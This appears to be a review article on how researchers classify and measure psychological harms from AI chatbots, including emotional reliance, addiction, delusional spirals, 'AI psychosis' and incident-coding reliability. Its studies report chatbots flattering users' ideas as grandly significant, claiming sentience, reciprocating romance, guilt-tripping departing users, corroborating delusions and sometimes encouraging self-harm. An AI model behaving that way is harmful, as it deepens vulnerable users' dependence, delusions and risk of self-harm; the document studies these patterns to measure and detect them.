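| Attachment | An emotional bond with the chatbot | A widow is fond of her companion and would miss it |
| Emotional reliance | Turning to the chatbot for comfort or to manage feelings | She talks to it whenever she feels low |
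| Emotional overreliance | Reliance that has become compulsive, exclusive or damaging to one's own judgement | She can't decide who was right in a quarrel until the companion has told her |
| Addiction | Loss of control over use, which continues despite serious damage to the person's life | She has tried to stop several times, and has lost her job through staying up to talk |

People don't have to pass through these in order. The translator may feel nothing for ChatGPT, and the widow may be deeply attached to a companion she talks to once a week. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* therefore separates how often people use a companion from how hard they find it to do without one.

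The line between reliance and overreliance is the hardest to draw. Researchers who study decision aids can say that someone overrelies on a navigation app if they follow it when it is wrong. Nguyen and colleagues point out that emotional support has no equivalent test, because nobody knows how much comfort from a chatbot is too much. They define overreliance by its qualities instead of its amount.

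Nguyen and colleagues say that overreliance does not itself establish harm, but they define it partly by a loss of autonomy, which Knox and colleagues treat as a harm in its own right. On that view, a woman who can no longer judge a quarrel for herself is already worse off, while one who opens the app more often than she means to may have lost only a few minutes.

### The dispute over addiction

The case for an addiction label rests largely on users' own accounts. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026; a different team from the one that simulated children) analysed 334 posts and comments from 14 Reddit forums. The "AI genie" phenomenon is the ability to get exactly what one wants with very little effort. The paper describes three types of addiction: escapist role-play, companionship, and "epistemic rabbit holes", in which the user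 keeps pursuing information or ideas.

They compared the posts with six components of behavioural addiction set out by the psychologist Mark Griffiths:

- salience: the activity dominates the person's thoughts
- mood modification: the person uses it to change how they feel
- tolerance: the person needs more of it for the same effect
- withdrawal: the person feels bad without it
- conflict: it interferes with the rest of life
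- relapse: the person tries to cut down and fails

Users described several of these, including conflict and relapse. Shen, Huang and colleagues accept that researchers shouldn't turn everyday behaviour into a disease, but argue that leaving a real problem undiagnosed also hurts people. If their types hold up, a label could also help with treatment. For example, finding a substitute activity might work better for someone hooked on role-play than for someone who uses a companion in place of friends.

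The posts are good evidence that some people feel unable to stop, but weaker evidence of a distinct addiction. The team searched for words such as "addiction" and "hooked" and chose forums where posts fitted existing definitions of behavioural addiction, so the posts it found were likely to resemble addiction.

*Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025) applied the same six components to teenagers' posts about Character.AI. Conflict was the most common, typically a wish to keep chatting alongside guilt about doing so. In 7.6% of posts, teenagers described losing relationships or becoming more isolated, and in 5% they had given up hobbies. Only 1.6% described needing more time or deeper engagement to stay satisfied, so there was little sign of tolerance. The evidence of withdrawal included teenagers who were upset when an update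 removed a feature, but people can be upset at losing something they enjoy without being dependent on it.

Even severe distress at losing a chatbot may not be withdrawal. When the companion app Soulmate shut down, some users reported grief, anxiety and trouble sleeping. *Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)* suggests that such distress may be an expected response to losing a source of support, and perhaps a matter for consumer protection. Companies can also make leaving harder. Shen, Huang and colleagues quote a Character.AI message telling users who were deleting their accounts that they would lose "the love that we shared". Someone who hesitates after reading that may be addicted, grieving or responding to the message.

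Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025), in *People are not becoming “AIholic”*, object to calling chatbot use an addiction at all. They say the term requires convincing evidence of negative consequences, impaired control, psychological distress and functional impairment (being unable to manage ordinary life). They found no such evidence for chatbots. At least four questionnaires for "ChatGPT addiction" already existed, all modelled on criteria for drug and alcohol disorders. Someone who often thinks about ChatGPT because their job involves it can score high on questions adapted from those criteria.

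People may also accept the label of addiction too easily. To Vima reports a study of 824 adults who used Instagram. When researchers encouraged participants to think of their use as addictive, most did so readily, and many were willing to call themselves addicted without showing real symptoms. If chatbot users are similar, a Reddit post that begins "I'm addicted" is weaker evidence of addiction than it seems.

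There is still no official diagnosis of chatbot addiction, and *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* (Vasiliu, 2026) reviews the subject without proposing one. The closest model is gaming disorder in the World Health Organization's classification of diseases. It requires impaired control, growing priority over other activities, and continued gaming despite negative consequences, typically over 12 months. A diagnosis on this model would include harm by definition, so addiction would be classed as an outcome. Even without a diagnosis, coders can record that a user tried to stop and failed, or lost a job because of late-night chats, and leave clinicians to decide what to call it.

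### The Taxonomy of Relational Risks

Nguyen and colleagues code reliance and harm separately. Their Taxonomy of Relational Risks lists 14 reliance behaviours, drawn from 44 studies of how people relate to AI, and 35 relational harms, drawn from 69 papers on relationships between people or between people and AI. A relational harm is an adverse consequence that arises within or through a relationship with a chatbot. It may affect the individual (distress, lost confidence), a particular relationship (dependency, eroded trust) or wider social life (isolation).

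The conversations came from adults who used Character.AI or Replika and had taken part in an earlier survey. Of the 303 people surveyed, 130 donated a total of 155 usable transcripts. The researchers removed 41 that consisted only of role-play, since a character's despair isn't necessarily the user's. This left 114 conversations from 110 people. Three to five coders labelled each conversation, and a label stayed only if most of them agreed. They coded a harm only if they could link it to the chatbot, which excluded misfortunes that a user merely told the chatbot about.

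Reliance behaviours appeared in 72 conversations (63.2%), but in 9.8% of users' messages. Five conversations contained about 61% of the messages with such behaviour.

The 63.2% figure includes users who did not necessarily rely on a chatbot too much. The most common behaviour, found in 58 conversations, was treating the chatbot as a genuine companion, and one user was counted for asking a character about its life as a spy. Telling the chatbot about one's private life also counted. The behaviours closest to overreliance were much rarer. In five conversations users claimed that only the chatbot could meet their needs, in five they said that it reduced their need for other people, and in one the user described compulsively returning to it.

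Observable harm appeared in 12 conversations (10.5%). The coders found 117 instances, most often negative emotions (37), dependency (19) and anger (14). At least 60 of the 72 conversations with reliance behaviours therefore contained no observable harm.

Nguyen and colleagues then examined which harms accompanied the five most frequent reliance behaviours:

| Reliance behaviour | Harms that most often accompanied it (number of times) |
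|---|---|
| Treating the chatbot as a genuine companion | Negative emotions (13), dependency (5), distress (4), attachment (3) |
| Sharing one's private life | Negative emotions (9), dependency (7), distress (5), sadness (5) |
| Emotional dependence | Dependency (11), negative emotions (10), attachment (5) |
| Trusting the chatbot's personal advice | Dependency (11), negative emotions (3), sadness (2) |
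| Deferring to its judgement about feelings | Dependency (6), negative emotions (2), sadness (2), undermined confidence (2) |

Some of the cases are clearly painful. A man told a chatbot that his wife of 20 years had been unfaithful, and it asked for his name. Another user felt guilty for not giving her companion enough time, though she also credited it with helping keep her alive. Others are harder to call harm. A user who had cheated on a partner wondered why talking about it always made her want to cry. Guilt of that kind might help her behave better.

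Part of the overlap in the table comes from the definitions. The reliance behaviour "emotional dependence" means relying on the chatbot for things like comfort and emotional support. The harm "dependency" means relying on it for emotional or practical support, with a note that this may become a problem when it is excessive or reduces autonomy. One example of dependency is a user's thanks for a comforting conversation. Coders could also count an outcome as a relational harm because it resulted from reliance on the chatbot, which guarantees some connection between the reliance behaviours and the harms. A stricter test would leave dependency and attachment out of the harms and check whether reliance was still associated with the others.

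### What a transcript can miss

The 10.5% could easily understate harm to these users, because coders could see an outcome only if the user wrote about it. They never found "isolation" or "physical adversity", a category that includes insomnia. The invented 15-year-old lost sleep and friends, but a transcript would show neither unless he told his companion, and he might not tell a companion that encourages him to stay up.

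Many of the records were also short. Among the 63 donors whose files had usable timestamps, the median chat history covered less than two and a half hours, but compulsive use can take months to develop. People in serious trouble may also have been less willing to share their conversations, or no longer able to.

Morrin and colleagues add that people in very different states of mind can use similar words. In their clinical experience, some of the patients at highest risk say the least, while others whose thoughts are very hard to follow may pose no danger to anyone.

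Co-occurrence also doesn't show that reliance caused the harm. Relying on a chatbot might make someone more distressed, but distressed people also have more reason to seek comfort. The man whose wife had been unfaithful had reason to be distressed and to seek comfort. The pairs in the table come from the 12 conversations that contained harm, so they don't show how often the same reliance behaviours occurred without it. Nguyen and colleagues make no causal claim and suggest following users over time to learn whether particular combinations of behaviour come before harm.

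They would like companies to watch for recurring patterns in the meantime. If a user kept deferring to the chatbot, for instance, it might ask for the user's own view before giving advice. Three open language models, tested under various settings, could detect 12 of the 14 reliance behaviours satisfactorily, but they missed every case of the other two, which were compulsive return and users saying they no longer needed other people. These were the rarest behaviours in the study but among the most worrying. The tests used one positive example for every four negative ones, a far higher share of positives than in ordinary conversation, so a real monitoring system would probably raise more false alarms.

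A false alarm could also cause harm. The woman who believed her companion had helped keep her alive might not welcome a message encouraging her to rely on it less.

### Conversations with delusions

The American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual defines delusions as fixed beliefs that do not change in light of conflicting evidence. Delusion can appear in all three columns. JCOTS lists delusions among the harms. The Youth AI Safety Institute tests for a mechanism, the chatbot's reinforcement of beliefs that reflect impaired reality. Weilnhammer and colleagues treat psychosis as a vulnerability that the user brings to the conversation.

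*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines what people and chatbots wrote in such cases, using logs from 19 users who reported psychological harm or whose relatives reported it. Many of the users came through the Human Line Project, a support group, and journalists had already written about some of them. The logs contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Where the researchers could identify the model, it was usually GPT-4o.

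Through discussions of physics, one user came to believe they had invented a way to see into the future and decided to notify space agencies. Another grew attached to a character while writing a screenplay, had the chatbot play the part, and developed romantic feelings for it. One user died by suicide. Others had delusions that lasted weeks and badly damaged their relationships and careers.

The team read the logs and developed 28 codes in five groups: sycophancy (six codes), romantic or platonic bonds (four), delusional content (eight), thoughts of suicide or violence and the chatbot's reactions to them (eight), and the user's isolation and mental health diagnoses (two). A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, then labelled every message.

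| What the message contained | Frequency |
|---|---|
| The chatbot gave the user or their ideas grand significance | 37.5% of chatbot messages |
| The chatbot restated what the user had said | 36.3% of chatbot messages |
| The chatbot implied or claimed that it was sentient | 21.2% of chatbot messages |
| The user showed delusional thinking | 15.5% of user messages |
| The user expressed suicidal thoughts | 69 messages, checked by hand |
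| The user expressed violent thoughts | 82 messages, checked by hand |

The scheme has separate codes for users and chatbots, so it can distinguish a delusion from the chatbot's endorsement of it. It can also show the order of events. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience.

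Conversations also continued for more than twice as long after a romantic message as after other messages. Moore and colleagues allow that romance may have kept people talking, but also that people already settling in for a long conversation may have been more likely to turn to romance.

The chatbot's replies to users in crisis were inconsistent. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, it discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56.4% of cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. The paper gives conflicting figures for how often the chatbot encouraged violence when users expressed violent thoughts: a third of cases in one place and 17% in another.

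These rates describe 19 people whom the researchers chose because something had gone wrong. The researchers excluded logs that showed no evidence of delusions and had no comparison group of heavy users who stayed well. Suppose 100 people have a delusional spiral and a chatbot claims to be sentient to all of them. If it also makes this claim to 50,000 people who are unaffected, only 0.2% of those who receive it have a spiral. Moore and colleagues estimated how common such claims were only among people with delusions, so a company can't use their rates to predict how likely delusions are among people who receive such claims.

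The labels are also imperfect, so some of the rates are probably too high. Human coders checked 280 messages that Gemini had marked as containing a particular code, and most of the coders agreed with the label in only 66% of cases. The logs contain no official diagnoses, and Moore and colleagues say that their codes characterise these conversations but cannot distinguish delusional ones from the rest.

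### What is "AI psychosis"?

Such cases are popularly called "AI psychosis", but no diagnostic manual recognises it. In *An Echo Chamber of One*, Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues (2026) weigh the arguments for making it a separate diagnosis. A diagnosis might prompt doctors to ask about chatbots when they assess new patients, and would let researchers and regulators count cases. The reported cases also look somewhat unusual. Patients have delusions, but hallucinations are rare and disordered speech isn't prominent. They withdraw from people while socialising intensely with a chatbot. Some welcome its guidance, whereas patients with classic delusions of control feel that an outside force has taken over their thoughts or actions.

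Au Yeung and colleagues based this description on press coverage and case reports, and they don't present it as a set of diagnostic criteria. Journalists may find a patient with muddled speech less quotable than one who believes he has awakened a machine.

In *Rethinking AI Psychosis*, Nielsen and Osler (2026) describe AI psychosis as "old wine in new bottles". They borrow a distinction from the psychiatrist Karl Jaspers between the form of an experience and its content. Someone convinced that the neighbours are spying on him may have schizophrenia, delusional disorder or Alzheimer's disease, and the right treatment depends on which. Grouping patients because their delusions involve chatbots would be like grouping patients with these three disorders because their delusions involve neighbours. Delusions about technology are not new either, since a psychiatric paper from 1919 described patients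 who believed that an "influencing machine" controlled them.

They also object that the term covers too much. One published definition includes any worsening of psychiatric symptoms after intense chatbot use, so it would cover a person with an anxiety disorder who worries more and sleeps less but can still tell what is real.

If there is no new disorder, chatbots might still trigger or worsen the existing ones. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the records of 215,712 patients who received mental health care at a medical centre in Tennessee. They found 28 with a diagnosed psychotic disorder whose notes described chatbot use that made the psychosis worse, and assigned each a role for the chatbot:

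| Role | Meaning | Patients |
|---|---|---|
| Amplifier | It worsens existing symptoms by validating distorted ideas | 18 |
| Object | It becomes the subject of the delusion | 6 |
| Catalyst | It brings on symptoms in someone previously healthy | 3 |
| Co-author | It develops a harmful story with the patient through conversation | 0 |
| None of these | | 1 |

This supports the view that chatbots mostly aggravate illness that has already begun. But having existing symptoms doesn't mean having a long-standing diagnosis, since 17 of the 28 were in their first psychotic episode. The same was true of 3 of 17 patients with psychotic disorders who had used AI in neutral ways, such as looking up recipes. Bergson and colleagues suggest that people in the early phase of psychosis may be particularly vulnerable.

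Some of these first episodes may have a less worrying explanation. According to *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, people in the early stages of psychosis often search online about their strange experiences, and may now ask a chatbot instead. The notes would then mention a chatbot even though it had not triggered the episode. The same review also describes how late-night chatbot use and withdrawal from other people could add to the risk in someone already predisposed to psychosis, even if the chatbot never endorsed a delusion.

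Individual cases often have several possible causes. *Lost in Delusion* lists a 26-year-old woman who came to believe she could digitally resurrect a dead sibling through a chatbot, after 36 hours of lost sleep and renewed stimulant use. Shah and Morrin (2026), in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, describe a man in his thirties whose chatbot supported his delusions and contradicted medical advice. Drugs may have started his episode, but the chatbot's responses could still have made it worse.

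Reports from outside hospitals suggest more new illness. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analysed 185 survey reports of harm, of which 44.9% involved a suspected first episode of mental illness and 11.4% a suspected worsening of an earlier one. Respondents may not know about symptoms that began before the chatbot use, so the first figure probably overstates how often a chatbot affected someone who was previously well.

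The delusion may also develop between the user and the chatbot. Psychiatrists use the term *folie à deux* for a delusion that two people share. In one account, the user's beliefs shape the chatbot's replies, which then strengthen those beliefs. *Speaking to No One* (Brosnahan and Lipińska, 2026) argues that it also matters that the exchange feels like a relationship although nobody is on the other side. The user feels that leaving would mean abandoning someone, but can stay only by ignoring the fact that no one is there. A user can resolve this conflict by deciding that the companion is real but suppressed.

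This would explain why the reminder "I'm only an AI" often fails to help, since the user can take it as proof of the suppression. Brosnahan and Lipińska make a philosophical argument and present no new data. They do not claim that chatbots are a primary cause of mental illness.

Bergson and colleagues found no cases in which a chatbot added to a patient's delusion, but this is weak evidence against a shared delusion. They worked from clinicians' notes, and a doctor who hasn't read the chats can't easily tell whether the chatbot added to a delusion or merely agreed with it. Moore and colleagues had the chats but not the medical histories. To tell which happened, researchers would need the chats and medical histories of the same patients, with some record of how firmly each patient held the belief before the conversations began.

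The accounts can also be true together. A person might be predisposed to psychosis, lose sleep because of a chatbot and then develop a delusion with its help. In a taxonomy, the predisposition would be context, the chatbot's contribution a mechanism, and the psychosis an outcome.

### Tests for a borderline category

One way to tell whether dependence or delusion is a harm in itself is to imagine it without further consequences and ask whether the person is still worse off. A widow who is fond of her companion chatbot, sleeps well and sees her friends does not seem worse off. If she can no longer make decisions without it, whether she is worse off depends on whether losing autonomy is a harm in itself. The same is true of a student who lets a chatbot run her life.

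Delusion is harder to classify. Harman counts disease among the states that are bad in themselves, so on that view psychosis would be a harm even to someone who enjoyed it. Nielsen and Osler hold that psychosis concerns psychiatry only if it involves distress, dysfunction or suffering. A false belief alone need not be a harm. A man who happily believes he has discovered a new law of physics, and never acts on it, may be wrong without being harmed.

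A category can also be worth including in a taxonomy because it predicts later outcomes. If users who show a behaviour later fare worse than otherwise similar users who don't, the behaviour is a risk factor, whether or not it is bad in itself. The evidence on dependence is mixed so far. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* cites research linking heavier chatbot use to greater loneliness and dependence over time, but also a large Japanese study in which companion use was associated with higher well-being, most strongly among very lonely people. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners* describes a randomised study over several weeks whose results also varied with how people used the chatbot and who they were.

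For delusion, Morrin and colleagues suggest measuring how certain users are after a conversation, whether they would still consider contrary evidence, how strongly they want to continue, and how they sleep that night. Even a good predictor of harm may not cause it. If reducing someone's reliance on a chatbot did not change their later loneliness, reliance would still be a useful warning sign but a poor target for treatment.

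Together, these tests allow a category to have two entries without double counting. Compulsive use in March can be an outcome of what happened in February and a risk factor for losing a job in June, as long as the coder records the dates. Anything that is neither bad in itself nor a predictor of something bad doesn't belong in a taxonomy of harm, and that may include much attachment.

When people disagree about whether something is bad, it helps to ask whether the user endorses it on reflection. A man who has thought about his reliance on a companion chatbot and would choose it again is in a different position from one who keeps deleting the app and reinstalling it. But a user's endorsement also depends on the alternatives available. One participant in Nguyen and colleagues' study felt sad to be confiding in an AI because there seemed to be no one else. Someone in that position might sensibly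 choose the chatbot and still wish they had people to confide in.

Reflection is least reliable when the problem affects judgement. In 40.5% of the 185 reports in *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use*, the person had lost insight into their condition and would presumably have endorsed the delusion if asked. Researchers could ask again after recovery, but the answer may still be unclear. One of Moore and colleagues' participants eventually told the chatbot that it was just an AI and might have lied, but then forgave it because a true friend "wouldn't just turn their back after one fight".

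## How reliably can the categories be applied to incidents and conversations?

A rule for telling dependence from its consequences helps only if two people apply it to the same case the same way. Researchers check this by asking coders to label the same cases separately. The simplest measure is the percentage of cases on which the coders agree, but it can mislead because coders sometimes agree by chance. If nearly every case belongs in one category, two coders who always choose that category will agree every time, even if they haven't read the cases.

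### Agreement beyond chance

Krippendorff's alpha corrects for luck. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, presents it as a way to judge how far one can trust data that people produce by drawing distinctions. Its general form is:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement)

Alpha is 1 if the coders agree on everything and 0 if they do no better than chance. It can also be negative.

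Suppose two coders sort ten incidents into "psychological harm" and "physical harm" and disagree about two of them. The observed disagreement is 2 ÷ 10 = 0.2. The expected disagreement is the chance that two of the 20 labels they assigned, drawn at random, would differ. It depends on how common each label is.

| | Both say psychological | Both say physical | They disagree | Expected disagreement | α |
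|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even split | 4 | 4 | 2 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| Lopsided split | 8 | 0 | 2 | 0.19 | −0.06 |

The coders agree on 80% of the incidents in each row. But in the second row, the two incidents labelled as physical harm each got that label from only one coder, so there is no reason to trust these labels for counting physical harms.

Krippendorff considers an alpha above 0.80 sufficient for firm conclusions, and one between 0.67 and 0.80 sufficient only for tentative ones. Cohen's kappa, another common statistic, also corrects for chance agreement, but is designed for two coders. A high score on either does not mean the labels are right, because coders may share the same mistake.

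Some categories are easy to apply. In *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), engineers sorted 156 breakdowns of AI services into four root causes, such as infrastructure failures. When they labelled 31 of these a second time, about 90% of the labels matched, with a kappa of 0.89. Engineers can usually look up whether a server failed. The causes of harm to a person are harder to label because there is no similar record of why, for example, a boy stopped seeing his friends.

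### A study of 1,331 incidents

In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) attempted the harder task of coding harm to children. They collected 1,331 publicly reported incidents in which AI harmed, or could plausibly have harmed, someone under 18. Of these, 1,143 came from the incident monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AI Incident Database.

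The incidents involve many kinds of AI, including apps that make fake nude images, TikTok's recommendations and a robotaxi that didn't stop for a school bus, so the totals are not counts of harm by chatbots. The coding scheme has no field for product type, so anyone who wanted only the chatbot incidents would have to pick them out by reading the summaries.

Each incident is labeled with at most one harm to an individual, at most one harm to a population or institution, and one failure mode, which is the mechanism most directly involved in the harm.

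| Code | Most frequent entries (number of incidents) |
|---|---|
| Individual harm | Representation, dignity and social identity (475); psychological (409); autonomy (135); physical and health (85) |
| Population harm | Representation and toxicity (476); physical harm to society or public safety (298); human rights and civil liberties (147) |
| Failure mode | Violation of contextual norms (398); malicious use (228); governance or regulatory noncompliance (227); overreliance or misleading anthropomorphic design (146) |

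The most common type of individual harm was sexualisation (316 incidents). In one incident, pupils at a Spanish school used an app to make fake nude images of female classmates, who had never used the app themselves.

The coders could not assign an individual harm in 112 of the 1,331 incidents because the reports had too little detail, yet they assigned a population harm in all but two. This is odd, because it is usually easier to tell that one child was hurt than that a population was. It also weakens the study's finding that harm to a child often goes with wider harm, since a scheme under which almost every incident counts as wider harm can't show how often harm spreads.

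Two coders separately labelled 150 randomly chosen incidents. Their agreement (alpha) was 0.73 for harm categories and 0.67 for failure modes, so Jiao and colleagues treat every finding about failure modes as provisional. The coders later settled their disagreements by discussion, but this doesn't show that another pair would have reached the same labels.

The 0.73 figure applies to broad categories such as "psychological". Jiao and colleagues give no figure for the narrower types within them, which a clinician or parent would most want to know about. The psychological types include addiction or compulsive use (79 incidents), self-harm (69) and emotional distress (36). The coders never used another type, "anxiety / distress", presumably because "emotional distress" already covered it.

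Coders agreed least, with a kappa of 0.58, on a flag for cases in which the reports did not confirm that harm had fully occurred. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) notes that definitions of an AI incident also differ on whether to include harm that could have happened. The OECD monitor collects reports of both actual and potential harm, so *Whose Risks Count?* screened each report for actual harm before counting it.

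### How one death was coded

One of the incidents is the death of a 14-year-old boy who had talked to a Character.AI persona for several months and died by suicide. Jiao and colleagues coded it as follows:

| Field | Code |
|---|---|
| Individual harm | Physical and health: loss of life |
| Population harm | Physical harm to society or public safety: damage to public health |
| Primary failure mode | Overreliance or misleading anthropomorphic design |
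| Contributing failures, which they noted but did not count | No referral to crisis help when he showed signs of self-harm; emotionally intimate conversation available to a minor |

"Loss of life" is an outcome, but the failure mode is harder to classify because it combines overreliance by users with anthropomorphic design by companies (making a product seem human). A reader of the totals can't tell which of the two the coders saw in any of the 146 incidents with this code. There is also no field for the child's age, so the records don't distinguish a 4-year-old from a 14-year-old.

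Because each incident gets only one harm code, this death is in the same category as a robot knocking down a child in a shopping centre. Any harm to the boy's mental state over those months is not counted in the psychological total. Jiao and colleagues reply that the failure mode captures the psychological pathway, but their coders agreed less on the failure mode than on the harm. And because their scheme treats self-harm as a type of psychological harm, the boy would probably have been counted in a different category had he survived, even if the chatbot had sent him the same messages.

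Jiao and colleagues classify the case inconsistently, as a physical harm in one passage and as a representative psychological harm in another. They also classify an Alexa speaker telling a child to touch a live plug with a coin as a psychological harm, but an AI toy telling a child to touch electrical parts as a physical harm. Either category is reasonable, which is a problem if only one is allowed.

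Coders recorded only the failure closest to the harm, so the missing crisis referral is not counted. A regulator therefore could not use the failure-mode totals to find out how many incidents involved such a failure. Letting coders tick several failures and mark one as the main one would fix this, but it would also give them more decisions to disagree about.

The codes also do not show that the chatbot caused the death. Jiao and colleagues use "pathway" for a harm and a failure mode that appear in the same incident, and they make no causal claim.

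### The boundaries that coders disputed

The coders had most trouble separating violations of contextual norms from noncompliance with rules, and improper use from malicious use.

Snapchat's chatbot, My AI, discussed unsuitable topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds. Jiao and colleagues call this a violation of contextual norms, meaning that the product did not meet people's expectations for that setting. A coder who knew of a law against the same conduct could reasonably have chosen noncompliance instead. If a country passed such a law, identical incidents could change category even though the product had not changed. The line between improper and malicious use depends on intent, which may not be clear from a news report. For example, a pupil who makes a video of a classmate saying something humiliating may have meant it as a joke.

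These disputes affect the individual counts more than the study's main conclusion. Jiao and colleagues group the failure modes into four families, and each disputed pair falls within one family. Failures in how people deployed and governed AI account for 779 incidents, and failures of the model itself account for 196. Moving cases between contextual norms and noncompliance would leave both numbers unchanged, but it could reverse the order of malicious use and noncompliance, which are one incident apart.

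### What gets reported

The 1,331 incidents are not a representative sample, even if agreement on how to categorise them were perfect. Every incident reached the researchers through a third party, such as a journalist, regulator or lawyer, and none includes a child's own account. Incidents of sexualisation outnumber those of addiction or compulsive use by four to one, but Jiao and colleagues warn that this may be because sudden, visible events that could lead to a court case are more likely to be reported publicly.

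The number of reports can also exceed the number of events. Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD monitor for chatbots and self-harm and found 77 matching entries for 2025. Three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and general articles. Jiao and colleagues took 86% of their incidents from the same monitor. They also excluded duplicates, but acknowledge that related events may still appear separately. The MIT tracker's automated ratings are based on the same records as the AI Incident Database, so they can't be used as independent confirmation of findings from that database.

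A rising count is hard to interpret for another reason. Mengesha and colleagues explain that it mixes three quantities:

reported incidents = exposure × harm per exposure × share of harm reported

Exposure is the number of opportunities for harm, such as conversations in which someone seeks help with suicidal thoughts. Researchers estimated this number for US users across all chatbots, along with the number of conversations in which the chatbot encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them.

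| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 |
| Conversations seeking support with suicidal thoughts or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million |
| Those in which the chatbot responded badly | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with a bad response | 60% | 33% |

On these estimates, chatbots responded better on average, but the number of bad responses still grew because many more people were asking for help. The database entries nevertheless suggest a sixfold deterioration.

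The totals, which are in the millions, are very uncertain. Mengesha and colleagues applied OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT to every other chatbot. OpenAI had measured bad responses in conversations it described as challenging, so the shares of bad responses may be too high for ordinary conversations. The trend is more reliable than the totals if the errors were similar in both years, but it would be wrong if ChatGPT improved and its competitors didn't. Allowing for uncertainty in the estimates, the researchers used their model to calculate a 59% probability that exposure had grown while the rate of harm had fallen.

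### Looking for harm on social media

Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Move Fast and Mend Things*, studied Reddit posts, which cover many things that no journalist would. They used a language model to search 5.7 million posts from January 2025 to June 2026, and kept 575,000 that it judged to be about harm from AI. The model then extracted short descriptions of the problems, merged similar ones and arranged the 20,000 most common into a taxonomy of 12 categories and 47 subcategories. These categories came from the posts, whereas Jiao and colleagues had started from existing taxonomies. A post could have several labels.

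This method found grief when a company withdraws or changes an AI companion, a harm that the researchers saw in none of the expert taxonomies they reviewed. The model assigned 8,477 posts to this category. The posts peaked in August 2025, when OpenAI first replaced GPT-4o, and in February 2026, when it retired GPT-4o for good. The change was visible in the posts within days.

The category "psychological distress and emotional harm" contains 82,024 posts, but this is not the number of people whom chatbots distressed. One person can write many posts, and half of the posts concern anxiety about AI in general, including fear of losing a job to it, which people can feel without using a chatbot. Another 19,100 posts concern addiction, dependency and over-reliance, and 5,393 concern severe crises or self-harm.

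When researchers checked 50 of the posts that the model selected in the first step, only 35 were about harm from AI. Rowe and colleagues accepted this to miss as few relevant posts as possible, and report that the model found 97% of the relevant posts in their test. But the model had selected half of the test posts, compared with only a tenth of the full collection. The published figures imply that it had wrongly rejected one of the other 50 test posts. At that rate, it would have missed about 100,000 relevant posts among the roughly 5.2 million it rejected. One error is too few for a reliable estimate, but the model could easily have found far fewer than 97% of the relevant posts in the full collection.

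To check the taxonomy labels, two researchers judged whether all, some or none of the model's labels were right for each of 60 posts. They agreed 71.7% of the time, with a kappa of only 0.309. Kappa was low partly because most of the labels were right, so the researchers would often have agreed by chance, as in the lopsided row of the worked example. Rowe and colleagues prefer Gwet's AC1, which is less sensitive to this imbalance and was 0.645.

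These numbers can't be compared directly with the 0.73 for child incidents, because Jiao's coders chose the categories themselves. The Reddit researchers saw the model's choice first and only had to accept or reject it, so two of them might both accept a label that neither would have chosen.

Reddit has its own reporting bias. Its users are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated, and people who are content with their chatbots have less reason to post in a forum for complaints. The taxonomy may also lack categories for rare harms, because it comes from the most common descriptions. Incident databases have nearly the opposite bias, since a death is rare but likely to make the news. Reddit is therefore better for noticing new everyday problems, and the databases are better for finding grave cases to investigate.

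### Detecting what chatbots write

A company can avoid both kinds of reporting bias by examining conversations directly. Akpinar and colleagues built detectors for the eight chatbot behaviours they treat as risk factors for psychological harm. They wrote the definitions first and did not change them afterwards.

| Behaviour | Counts | Does not count |
|---|---|---|
| Claiming consciousness | It says it wants to go on existing | It summarises a debate about conscious machines |
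| Claiming human experience | It recalls its childhood | It tells a story that it clearly presents as an illustration |
| Claiming physical embodiment | It says it is sitting next to the user | It says it searched the web |
| Claiming emotions | It says it misses the user | It says it is happy to help |
| Attachment reinforcement | It asks the user to stay because it would be lonely | It offers to continue later |
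| Human-replacement encouragement | It says the user is better off with it than with friends | It says it can add to other support |
| Unconditional-agreement promise | It promises never to question the user's choices | It supports one particular decision |
| Privacy-violation encouragement | It explains how to get into a partner's phone | It explains the user's own phone settings |

Real examples are scarce, so the team generated artificial ones. For each behaviour, a language model wrote 700 single messages and 300 longer scenarios designed to provoke it. The team sent most of these to Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek-V4-Pro2 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which gave 47,062 usable replies. GPT-5.4.2 judged each reply three times for nearly every behaviour, and the majority judgement became the label. Only 2.7% of the labels were positive.

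One person then checked 2,959 of the labels and agreed with 92.4% of them. With only one human annotator, the check doesn't measure whether two people would agree on what counts as claiming emotions, for example. The 92.4% is also not corrected for chance agreement.

The best detector works in two stages. A simple statistical model picks out suspicious replies, and a language model then judges only those. A reply is flagged if both stages find the behaviour. Two numbers describe how well this works:

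precision = correct flags ÷ all flags

recall = correct flags ÷ all replies that contain the behaviour

On replies that the human had labelled and the team had set aside for testing, the detector's precision averaged 0.86 and its recall 0.76. At these rates, if 100 replies contained a behaviour, the detector would find 76 of them and wrongly flag about 12 others. It did worst at detecting chatbots' claims to have emotions, which makes it less useful for studying companion chatbots.

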